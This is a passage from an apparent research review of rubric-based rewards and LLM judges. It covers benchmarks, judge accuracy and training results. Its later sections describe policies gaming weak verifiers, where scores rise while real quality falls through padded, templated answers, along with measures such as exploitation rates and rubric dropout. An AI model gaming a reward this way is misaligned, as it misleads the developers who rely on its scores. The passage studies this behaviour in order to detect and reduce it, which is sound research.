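Criteria should follow the user's intent and not just the wording. Surge AI gives the example of a user who asks for the last three characters of each filename to get the file extensions. A criterion that requires three characters rewards code that fails on ".jpeg" and ".c".

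The writers also test each criterion on the verifier. They mark an answer by hand and check that the verifier gives the same verdict, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict flips and check that the verifier's does too. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the verifier flagged "his heart", so the writers specified that alliteration means repeating stressed initial consonants.

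Finally, they adjust the difficulty so that strong models sometimes succeed. On a June 2026 leaderboard, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of the test prompts.

#### Training results

Mehta and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the verifier and the share of criteria met as the reward. An all-or-nothing reward would hardly have been possible, because the policy initially met only 57.9% of the criteria. The median prompt had 19 criteria, and if each were met independently, the policy would write a perfect answer about three times in 100,000. The figure would be higher if the criteria tended to be met together, but probably still too low. In a separate experiment with agents, Surge AI reports that switching from pass/fail to partial credit raised the share of tasks that gave any signal from 16.8% to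 82.7%.

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints, held-out prompts (criteria met) | 57.9 | 73.4 |
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| AdvancedIF, single requests | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| AdvancedIF, earlier instructions in a conversation | 28.8 | 35.9 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5 | 34.9 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 |
| MultiChallenge, remembering instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 |

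After training, the policy met almost as many held-out criteria as a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size without this training (73.9%). The larger gains on conversations and system prompts are surprising because every training prompt was a single request. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many demands is the same skill whether they arrive in one message or over several turns.

Surge AI says on its website that it helped Meta build AdvancedIF, and He and colleagues name Surge as their vendor, although ComplexConstraints describes the benchmark as independently designed, with different rubric authors. Similar instructions to writers could make the two datasets resemble each other, so the 10-point gain on MultiChallenge is better evidence of transfer than the AdvancedIF result. The results come from a single training run.

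The experiment also has no control for the rubrics themselves. Mehta and colleagues note that their 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF is larger than RIFL's 6.7, but they concede that the starting models and methods differ. To test the effect of expert rubrics, they would need to compare their results with those of the same policy trained on the same prompts using model-written rubrics or a scalar reward model. They did not test the four design decisions separately either.

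The evidence for strict formats is mostly anecdotal. In one MultiChallenge conversation, the user asks for replies of no more than three sentences, and eight turns later asks how to photograph the Milky Way. The untrained policy wrote five sentences in all four runs, while the trained one wrote exactly three each time. A reward that averages the criteria would not obviously encourage this, because with 19 criteria, an answer that breaks only the length limit still earns 18/19, or about 0.95. Each format rule counts for less as the rubric gets longer.

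### A small run on AdvancedIF prompts

A much cheaper experiment shows that such gains can be fragile. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used their open-source software for scoring with rubrics to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 of AdvancedIF's 402 single requests, keeping the other 81 for validation. The reward was a weighted average of verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash, which cost about $12 for the whole run.

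At the best checkpoint, halfway through training, 30 of the 81 validation answers were perfect, up from 21. Answers were also 33% shorter on average, so the gain in score didn't come from padding. In a rough breakdown by keyword, the model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some about content and facts.

Rao and Callison-Burch chose that checkpoint because it did best on the same 81 prompts, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the number of perfect answers rose only from 25 to 26. The answers and the judge both changed, so it isn't clear which accounts for the difference.

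Training for longer made the policy worse. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and 0.698 in the next two. The validation score fell from 0.756 before training to 0.629 at the last check. Reward hacking would have pushed the training score up, so unstable training on a few hundred repeated prompts is a more likely cause.

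## When rubrics written by models mislead the judge

Few training prompts come with an expert's rubric, so a language model usually has to write one. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these rubrics can make a judge less accurate. They asked Qwen3-8B to pick the best of four answers to RewardBench 2 prompts, with and without a rubric that the same model had written from the prompt alone. Its average accuracy over the five subsets other than Ties fell from 57.04% without the rubric to 50.63% with it. Chen and colleagues cite a larger fall for GPT-4o, from 55.6% to 42.9%, on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

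The table shows where Qwen3-8B gained and lost. Eval-Skill, in the last column, is the alternative that Yue and colleagues propose.

| Subset | No rubric | Own rubric | Rubric by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eval-Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 30.0 | 34.7 | 41.1 | 42.8 |
| Factuality | 52.2 | 45.3 | 50.5 | 64.3 |
| Focus | 74.4 | 74.0 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Math | 59.0 | 58.1 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
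| Safety | 69.6 | 41.1 | 53.4 | 93.3 |
| Average | 57.0 | 50.6 | 57.0 | 70.5 |

Safety accounts for 5.7 of the 6.4 points lost. As with RLCF's checklists, this is probably because a rubric based on a harmful request penalises refusals.

Qwen3-8B's own rubrics raised its accuracy on precise instructions by 4.7 points. That is only about three of the 60 prompts tested from this subset, but the gain also appears with other models. Yue and colleagues tested 15 combinations of judge and rubric writer, and accuracy on precise instructions rose in 12. Accuracy on safety and factuality fell in all 15.

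### What goes wrong in the rubrics

Yue and colleagues took 200 failed runs from each subset and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash sort them by cause, using an early version of a taxonomy called RIFT. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has nine types of failure. A rubric can leave out a requirement, check something the task doesn't need, or accept only one way of meeting a requirement. Its criteria can be vague, impossible to verify, repetitive or easy to game. A single criterion can also combine several demands or have the wrong weight.

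In the failed runs, missing criteria were the most common problem (34.2%), followed by misaligned or overly rigid ones (24.1%). For mathematics and precise instructions, many failures occurred because the judge made mistakes on checks that the rubric required.

These shares are rough, because language models are poor at identifying defects in rubrics. Aich and colleagues planted known defects in expert rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name them. It was right 56.7% of the time, and only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned had that defect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have a similar bias.

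Yue and colleagues blame the failures mainly on writing the rubric without seeing the answers. Suppose two summaries of a report both have three bullets and no commas, but one describes a 20% rise in sales as a doubling. A rubric written from the prompt alone might require "the main points", which both summaries cover. A writer who had seen the summaries could add a criterion about the sales figure.

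### Eval-Skill: one guide for a whole domain

Eval-Skill replaces the rubric for each prompt with a single set of instructions for a domain, such as safety or factuality. The instructions include a workflow for comparing answers and setting priorities, along with principles for particular situations. A workflow has an obvious place for a rule like "if the request is harmful, prefer a refusal", unlike a flat list of criteria.

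To build a skill, DeepSeek-V4-Flash analyzes the judge's attempts at 100 cases with known best answers and proposes five workflows. The system tests these on the same 100 cases, keeps the best two and merges them into a third. It then adds principles to all three and keeps the highest-scoring version. With the resulting skills, Qwen3-8B scored 70.48% on the remaining cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose from 68.27% to 86.78%.

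The comparison favours the skills, because they were derived from 100 labelled cases per domain in the same benchmark and the rubrics weren't. A skill may partly encode the preferences behind that benchmark's labels. When Yue and colleagues used the Focus skill on the factuality subset, accuracy was about a fifth lower than without a skill. They haven't used Eval-Skill to train a policy with reinforcement learning. A skill for a whole domain also can't list the hard rules of a particular prompt, so the judge has to find those itself.

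### RubricBench: model-written against human rubrics

RubricBench, the collection of difficult pairs in which the worse answer is often the more polished one, comes with human rubrics. Two annotators each wrote yes/no criteria from the instruction, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Zhang and colleagues then had each judge compare the same answers without a rubric, with its own rubric and with the human one. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

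| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Here the judges' own rubrics helped, though usually by only a few points. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points for all seven judges tested. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that tend to mislead judges. But the gap also appeared when people did the judging, so weak judges don't explain it. On a sample of 100 pairs, people chose correctly 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini.

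#### Missing, invented and misweighted criteria

Zhang and colleagues compared generated criteria with human ones. The prompt from OpenRubrics produced 15.4 criteria per instruction, which covered 47.5% of the human criteria. The other four methods covered between 26.3% and 53.8%. Across the five methods, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion.

Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but that term is too strong. Most human rubrics have only four to six items, so they could easily omit a sensible criterion. But some of the generated criteria are clearly harmful. One user asked what 120,000 would come to in savings after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked.

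Misweighting seems to be a smaller problem. The rubrics have no numerical weights to compare, but 13.7% of the generated criteria were strict about something unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. Experts can misweight criteria too. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria, although GPT-5.5 simulated the expert panel that decided which criteria were essential.

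Zhang and colleagues don't work out how much of the accuracy gap each kind of error causes, but one of their experiments suggests that missing criteria may not explain all of it. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric. Yet a generated rubric that covers 47.5% of a five-item human one also contains about two of the human criteria. The surplus criteria may outweigh the useful ones, or models may recover mainly the obvious criteria, which both answers meet. Deleting the unmatched criteria and judging again would show which explanation is right.

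Generating more rubrics doesn't help. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%.

### C2: a judge that can reject a rubric

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) studied how much the quality of a generated rubric matters. They trained judges on 5,000 preference pairs and tested them on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The base model wrote five rubrics for each comparison after seeing both answers. GPT-5 rated the rubrics, and Kawabata and Sugawara kept 300 comparisons that had at least one good rubric and one poor one.

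| Rubric | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| Random | 62.4 | 48.3 |
| Rated good | 74.7 | 58.5 |
| Rated poor | 49.3 | 39.6 |

A random rubric made little difference on average, but poor ones lowered accuracy by about 11 points, so the judges were evidently using even the bad rubrics. The rating method accounts for some of this difference, because GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it separated the better answer from the worse.

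C2 trains the judge to decide whether to trust a rubric. It needs only preference pairs. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and the method measures how each one shifts the same model's judgement:

$$m = \log p(\text{better answer}) - \log p(\text{worse answer})$$

Let m₀ be this margin without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if the margin with it is above both 0 and m₀, and misleading if the margin is below both. Suppose the model gives the better answer a 60% chance without a rubric, so m₀ is 0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 75% (m = 1.10) is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% (m = −0.85) is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the model still chooses correctly.

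The most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair then serve as training data. The rubric generator learns from them by DPO, and the judge learns by GRPO, with rewards for choosing the better answer and for labelling the rubric correctly. After training, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric.

Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% over four benchmarks with C2, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics and 75.6% when that judge used its own rubrics. Tulu3-8B averaged 58.3% with C2, 55.0% without rubrics and 52.8% with its own rubrics. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens, but it still led by roughly two points on RewardBench when the other judge used the same amount of computation for majority voting.

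C2's main benefit is robustness to poor rubrics. When Kawabata and Sugawara raised the share of poor rubrics from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. Replacing the judge with one that couldn't reject rubrics lowered accuracy more than replacing the trained generator with an untrained one. With Tulu3-8B, however, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when 90% of the rubrics were good, probably because it rejected some good ones.

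### When generated rubrics help

Not seeing the answers is probably not the main problem, since human rubrics work on RubricBench even though the people who wrote them didn't see the answers either. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence. Its method, SVR, builds a bank of criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs, keeps those that separate better answers from worse ones, and learns which to use for which prompts. At test time it picks six criteria from the prompt alone, yet it nearly matches human rubrics on RubricBench. The preference pairs come from HelpSteer3, one of RubricBench's sources, so the shared source may help SVR even though Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text.

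Sun and colleagues also tested RRD (*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, 2026), which shows the rubric writer a set of sample answers. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Judge and test | Rubric writer | What the writer sees | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | same model | prompt | 57.0 | 50.6 |
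| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | prompt | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, RubricBench | same model | prompt | 55.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, RubricBench | RRD | prompt, sample answers | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, RubricBench | SVR | prompt | 55.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, RubricBench | people | prompt | 55.2 | 83.1 |
| Tulu3-8B, four benchmarks | same model | prompt, both answers | 55.0 | 52.8 |
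| Tulu3-8B, four benchmarks | Qwen3-32B | prompt, both answers | 55.0 | 70.4 |

A model doesn't need to see the answers to write a good rubric, and seeing them doesn't guarantee a good one. Tulu3-8B's own rubrics lowered its accuracy even though it had seen both answers, while the two models that wrote the best rubrics on RubricBench hadn't seen any.

Rubrics written by a stronger model help a weak judge. Qwen3-8B judged less accurately with its own rubrics, and rubrics from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed that loss but gave no net gain. Rubrics from Qwen3-32B raised Tulu3-8B's accuracy by 15 points. But Qwen3-32B had seen both answers, and each rubric in C2 opens with the writer's reasoning, so some rubrics may simply have passed on the larger model's preference. On RubricBench, even a strong model gained nothing from writing its own rubrics, as GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with them and 61.1% without.

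Training a judge to use rubrics isn't enough either. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the Rubric-ARM judge scored 62.0% without rubrics and 60.8% with rubrics from its own trained generator. They gave all the judges the same prompt, which may have put Rubric-ARM at a disadvantage. Unlike Rubric-ARM, C2's judge was also trained on misleading rubrics, and removing those hurt C2 more than any other change Kawabata and Sugawara tried.

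The successful methods all test rubrics against real answers before using them. SVR keeps criteria that separate known good answers from known bad ones. Eval-Skill selects instructions by their accuracy on labelled cases, and C2 trains on rubrics whose effect has been measured. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) do something similar without preference labels, refining the rubric based on the share of sample answers that pass each criterion. They report scores that agree 9% better with expert rubrics than those from the best competing generator. Most of these methods also use more data or computation than a model that writes one rubric from a prompt, so testing may not explain all of the improvement.

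#### QUBRIC: changing the prompt as well

*QUBRIC* extends this idea to training a policy. It first rewrites vague prompts as specific scenarios, using key points from the answers of four strong models. It then compares a strong model's answer with the policy's and turns the differences into criteria. Finally, it keeps only prompts that the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time, so that GRPO has reward differences to learn from.

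The table shows results for a Qwen2.5-32B policy. The last two rows are versions of *QUBRIC* with one part removed.

| Training | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.0 | 71.0 |
| Programmatic checks only | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, with length penalty | 79.6 | 71.4 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 80.4 | 68.6 |
| *QUBRIC* | 82.3 | 76.5 |
| *QUBRIC* without the filter | 82.8 | 69.7 |
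| *QUBRIC* without the contrast | 82.7 | 71.1 |

The filter and the contrast both matter a great deal for general quality. Rewriting the prompts matters too, because rubrics for the original prompts left the policy worse than before on both tests. But the rewriting has to be done carefully. In one case, a rewriter without the key points turned a question about safe testosterone levels into one about a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the rubric gave them the same score. When the rewriter had the key points, 10 of 13 criteria separated the answers.

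*QUBRIC* gets good rubrics partly by choosing requests that are easier to write rubrics for, so its success is limited for developers who want a policy to follow users' requests as written.

### Hard rules and principles

A rubric writer can copy a hard rule from the prompt, but it has to infer a principle. Several results suggest that models do the first more reliably. Generated rubrics usually improved accuracy on precise instructions in Yue and colleagues' tests, even when they did damage elsewhere. On RubricBench, the gap between generated and human rubrics was smallest for instruction following:

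| Judge | Instruction following | Chat | Science and maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11 | 28 | 19 | 29 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 18 | 34 | 34 | 64 |

The figures are percentage points, and the instruction-following column is based on only about 100 pairs. Removing the contrast from *QUBRIC* also left IFEval scores unchanged, which is expected if the rubric writer can find format rules without comparing answers.

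All of this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies counts the hard rules in the generated rubrics or compares that count with the number of principles. IFEval would make the count easy, because every prompt comes with a record of its constraints.

Models also invent hard rules. In one RubricBench example, a user asked for Java code to convert any SQL query into a MongoDB query, and the model's rubric required a specific software library that the user hadn't mentioned. The human rubric required the answer to state that covering every case is unrealistic. A judge that prioritizes hard rules would enforce the invented library requirement as strictly as a real one.

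Even a correct hard rule may have little effect. In another RubricBench case, the human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer for its better explanation.

In training, *QUBRIC* may dilute format rules in the same way as ComplexConstraints. It gives explicit constraints a weight of 3, but it gives other core criteria the same weight, and criteria specific to the prompt make up 70% of the reward. If a rubric has ten core criteria and three optional ones with a weight of 1, breaking one format rule costs

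$$0.7 \times \frac{3}{10 \times 3 + 3 \times 1} \approx 0.06$$

out of a maximum reward of 1. A policy can easily recover that much by meeting one more criterion about content, which may be part of the reason why *QUBRIC* improved Arena-Hard while its IFEval score fell.

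## Medicine and science: how policies game a rubric reward

A policy can raise its rubric score by adding content while getting worse at something the rubric gives little weight, as *QUBRIC*'s falling IFEval score suggests. The clearest evidence of how this happens comes from medical and scientific questions, where programs can check very little and the reward depends on a language model's judgments. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, produced most of this evidence.

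### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on a similar number of science prompts. Language models, guided by a reference answer, wrote an average of seven or eight criteria per prompt. GPT-4o-mini then scored the policy's answers against these criteria. In the baseline runs, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

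The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. With explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion and a weighted sum combines the verdicts. With implicit aggregation, the judge gets the whole rubric, with the importance of each criterion, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall. In relative terms, it scored up to 31% higher than the single-rating baseline on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

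Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weights can be brittle, and one of their rubrics illustrates this. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, and the safe dose is one of seven criteria. With their weights (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall), the total is 5.3. An answer that gets everything right except the dose earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer with the right dose that leaves out the worked steps and the patient's readings earns 3.9/5.3, or 0.74. A judge that gives one overall rating can treat the wrong dose as decisive, but it doesn't have to.

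A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. It trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric runs used implicit aggregation.

| Reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Single rating | 23.9 |
| Single rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by o3-mini without a reference answer | 32.0 |
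| Rubric written by o3-mini with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

The rubric added 4.2 points with a reference answer and 8.1 without one. The gain doesn't depend on knowledge from a stronger model, because rubrics that GPT-4o-mini wrote for itself led to a score of 32.7%. This is better evidence for rubrics than most instruction-following comparisons, since the judge and the training method stayed the same. The size of the gain is less certain, because the rubric's advantage ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 points across judges in another set of medical runs.

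GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers. If a policy had learned during training to exploit that model's mistakes, doing so might have raised its HealthBench score too.

### Training against a weak or a strong verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of exploitation. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, and the reward was a weighted sum. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

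Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked these answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not count toward the reward. On the untrained policy's medical answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong verifier agreed on 92.1%.

To measure hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training verifier has just started to credit. Their exploitation rate at checkpoint t is

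$$E_t = \frac{\text{total weight of new credits that all three judges reject}}{\text{total weight of all new credits}}$$

Both totals cover all the test prompts and use the rubrics' own weights. A credit is new if the verifier marks the criterion as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. If the verifier newly credits five equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects two of them, the rate is 40%.

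Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak verifier in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy increasingly gamed the verifier. Suppose the verifier newly credits 100 criteria early in training, 61 correctly and 39 wrongly. If the easy improvements later run out and only 21 new credits are correct, 39 wrong ones would make up 65% of the total, even though their number hasn't changed. A criterion that loses credit at one checkpoint and regains it at the next also counts as new.

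Other results do show harm. In the weak-verifier medical run, the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training verifier's reward kept rising. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, peaked at 0.293 and ended at 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong verifier, it peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. In science, the panel's reward under the weak verifier levelled off but hardly fell.

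The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of medical answers, its unanimous verdicts had a macro-F1 of 80.5 against experts' labels, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, was therefore only about 4 points worse than the panel on ordinary answers, but a small gap like this can grow large in training, because training reinforces answers that the verifier overrates.

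#### What the verifiers got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of every wrong credit, 53,447 in all, and a smaller model sort the descriptions into three groups:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires three items, each with an explanation, and the verifier accepts a bare list |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | The answer recommends a test but never says why, and the verifier fills in the reason |
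| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The answer mentions the right topic but not the claim that the criterion requires |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The researchers take this as a sign that language models are generally weak at checking rubrics. The classification assumes the panel was always right, since the prompt told GPT-5.4 to explain why the verifier had failed. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first kind of error, but the study didn't test this.

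### Early stopping and rubric dropout

A developer who could afford three frontier judges throughout training would have less reason to use a weak verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy first writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in view. The method then measures how likely those same answers are with and without the rubric:

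$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\right]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer has an average of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy without the rubric now behaves more as it would if it could read it.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop, which wasn't possible from the verifier's own reward.

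In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the panel's measure when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. The best panel reward in the weak-verifier run was only 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it knew them, so training mainly had to teach it to predict the criteria in a rubric it couldn't see.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, reports the same divergence with newer policies. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. On difficult HealthBench prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in a judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but couldn't make one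 curve fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy does.

Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer hit the length limit. The proposed remedy is to drop a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, dropping the same ones for all answers in a group. A template that satisfies "well organised" then gets no reward on the steps where that criterion is missing.

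Leaving out about half the criteria (dropout) raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peaks stayed about the same, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Dropout slows this kind of gaming but doesn't stop it. It also wouldn't help with an underweighted format rule, because on average each criterion keeps the same weight relative to the others.

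### When the verifier is right but the rubric is incomplete

A better verifier can't help with something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the policy from the strong-verifier medical run with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it. The paper's table of majority votes, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%.

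The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The self-internalization gap would not have revealed this decline, because it measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, and it kept narrowing until the end of the run.

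Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which give credit for including facts, safety disclaimers or points of style, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require the answer to avoid errors or unwanted content, accounted for 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

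During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With the criteria weighted by importance, the first change added about 13.4 points to a score out of 100 and the second subtracted about 0.2. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

#### Is the balance of the rubric to blame?

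Shan and Shao present this explanation as an established mechanism, but the original study describes its evidence as correlational, and some of that evidence is weaker than it looks.

The fall in factual correctness partly reflects length. When answers to the same prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to make more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of incorrect claims hardly changed (correlation −0.008). Under the instructions for judging without a rubric, an answer with five or more false claims gets the lowest correctness rating, however many true claims it contains, and a long list with several errors should score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. So these judges had no rubric for the particular prompt, but their general instructions favoured short answers. A patient may well want short, accurate answers, but different instructions could have produced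 a smaller preference for the untrained model.

The four training runs also show that the rubric's balance can't be the only cause. The last column gives the change in GPT-5.4's overall rating.

| Run | Growth in answer length | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak verifier | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
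| Science, strong verifier | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The two runs in each domain used the same rubrics, but the one with the weak verifier produced longer answers and lost much more quality. Verifier errors evidently make the problem worse, even if an incomplete rubric starts it.

When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in only 57% of the cases that weren't ties. The researchers suggest that the effects are smaller because HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria. That balance can't explain these judges' preference, because they never saw HealthBench's rubrics and the policy had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics as before. A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew by only 1.7 times.

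The obvious experiment is to change the balance of criteria and train again. Gunjal and colleagues came close when they removed all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. This may be only weak evidence against the explanation, because HealthBench also mostly rewards answers for what they include and may not detect the errors that pitfalls prevent. Some pitfalls were also badly worded. The one in the bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", so giving it a positive weight would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

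### A reward that makes answers shrink

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, provide better causal evidence because they changed only the reward. Their strict grounding reward is 1 if the context or reliable general knowledge supports every factual sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. It penalises unsupported content but gives no credit for useful content, so the easiest way for a policy to score higher is to say less. If each factual sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 16 of them scores 1 about 44% of the time, and an answer with eight does so about 66%.

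Their rubric reward instead gives credit for the required and optional points that an answer covers, without checking its other claims. The table shows the share of answers with full support, the coverage score from 0 to 1, and the average number of factual sentences.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported | Coverage | Sentences | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: supported | Coverage | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
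| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| Half grounding, half rubric | 25.8% | 0.48 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.46 | 17.3 |
| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

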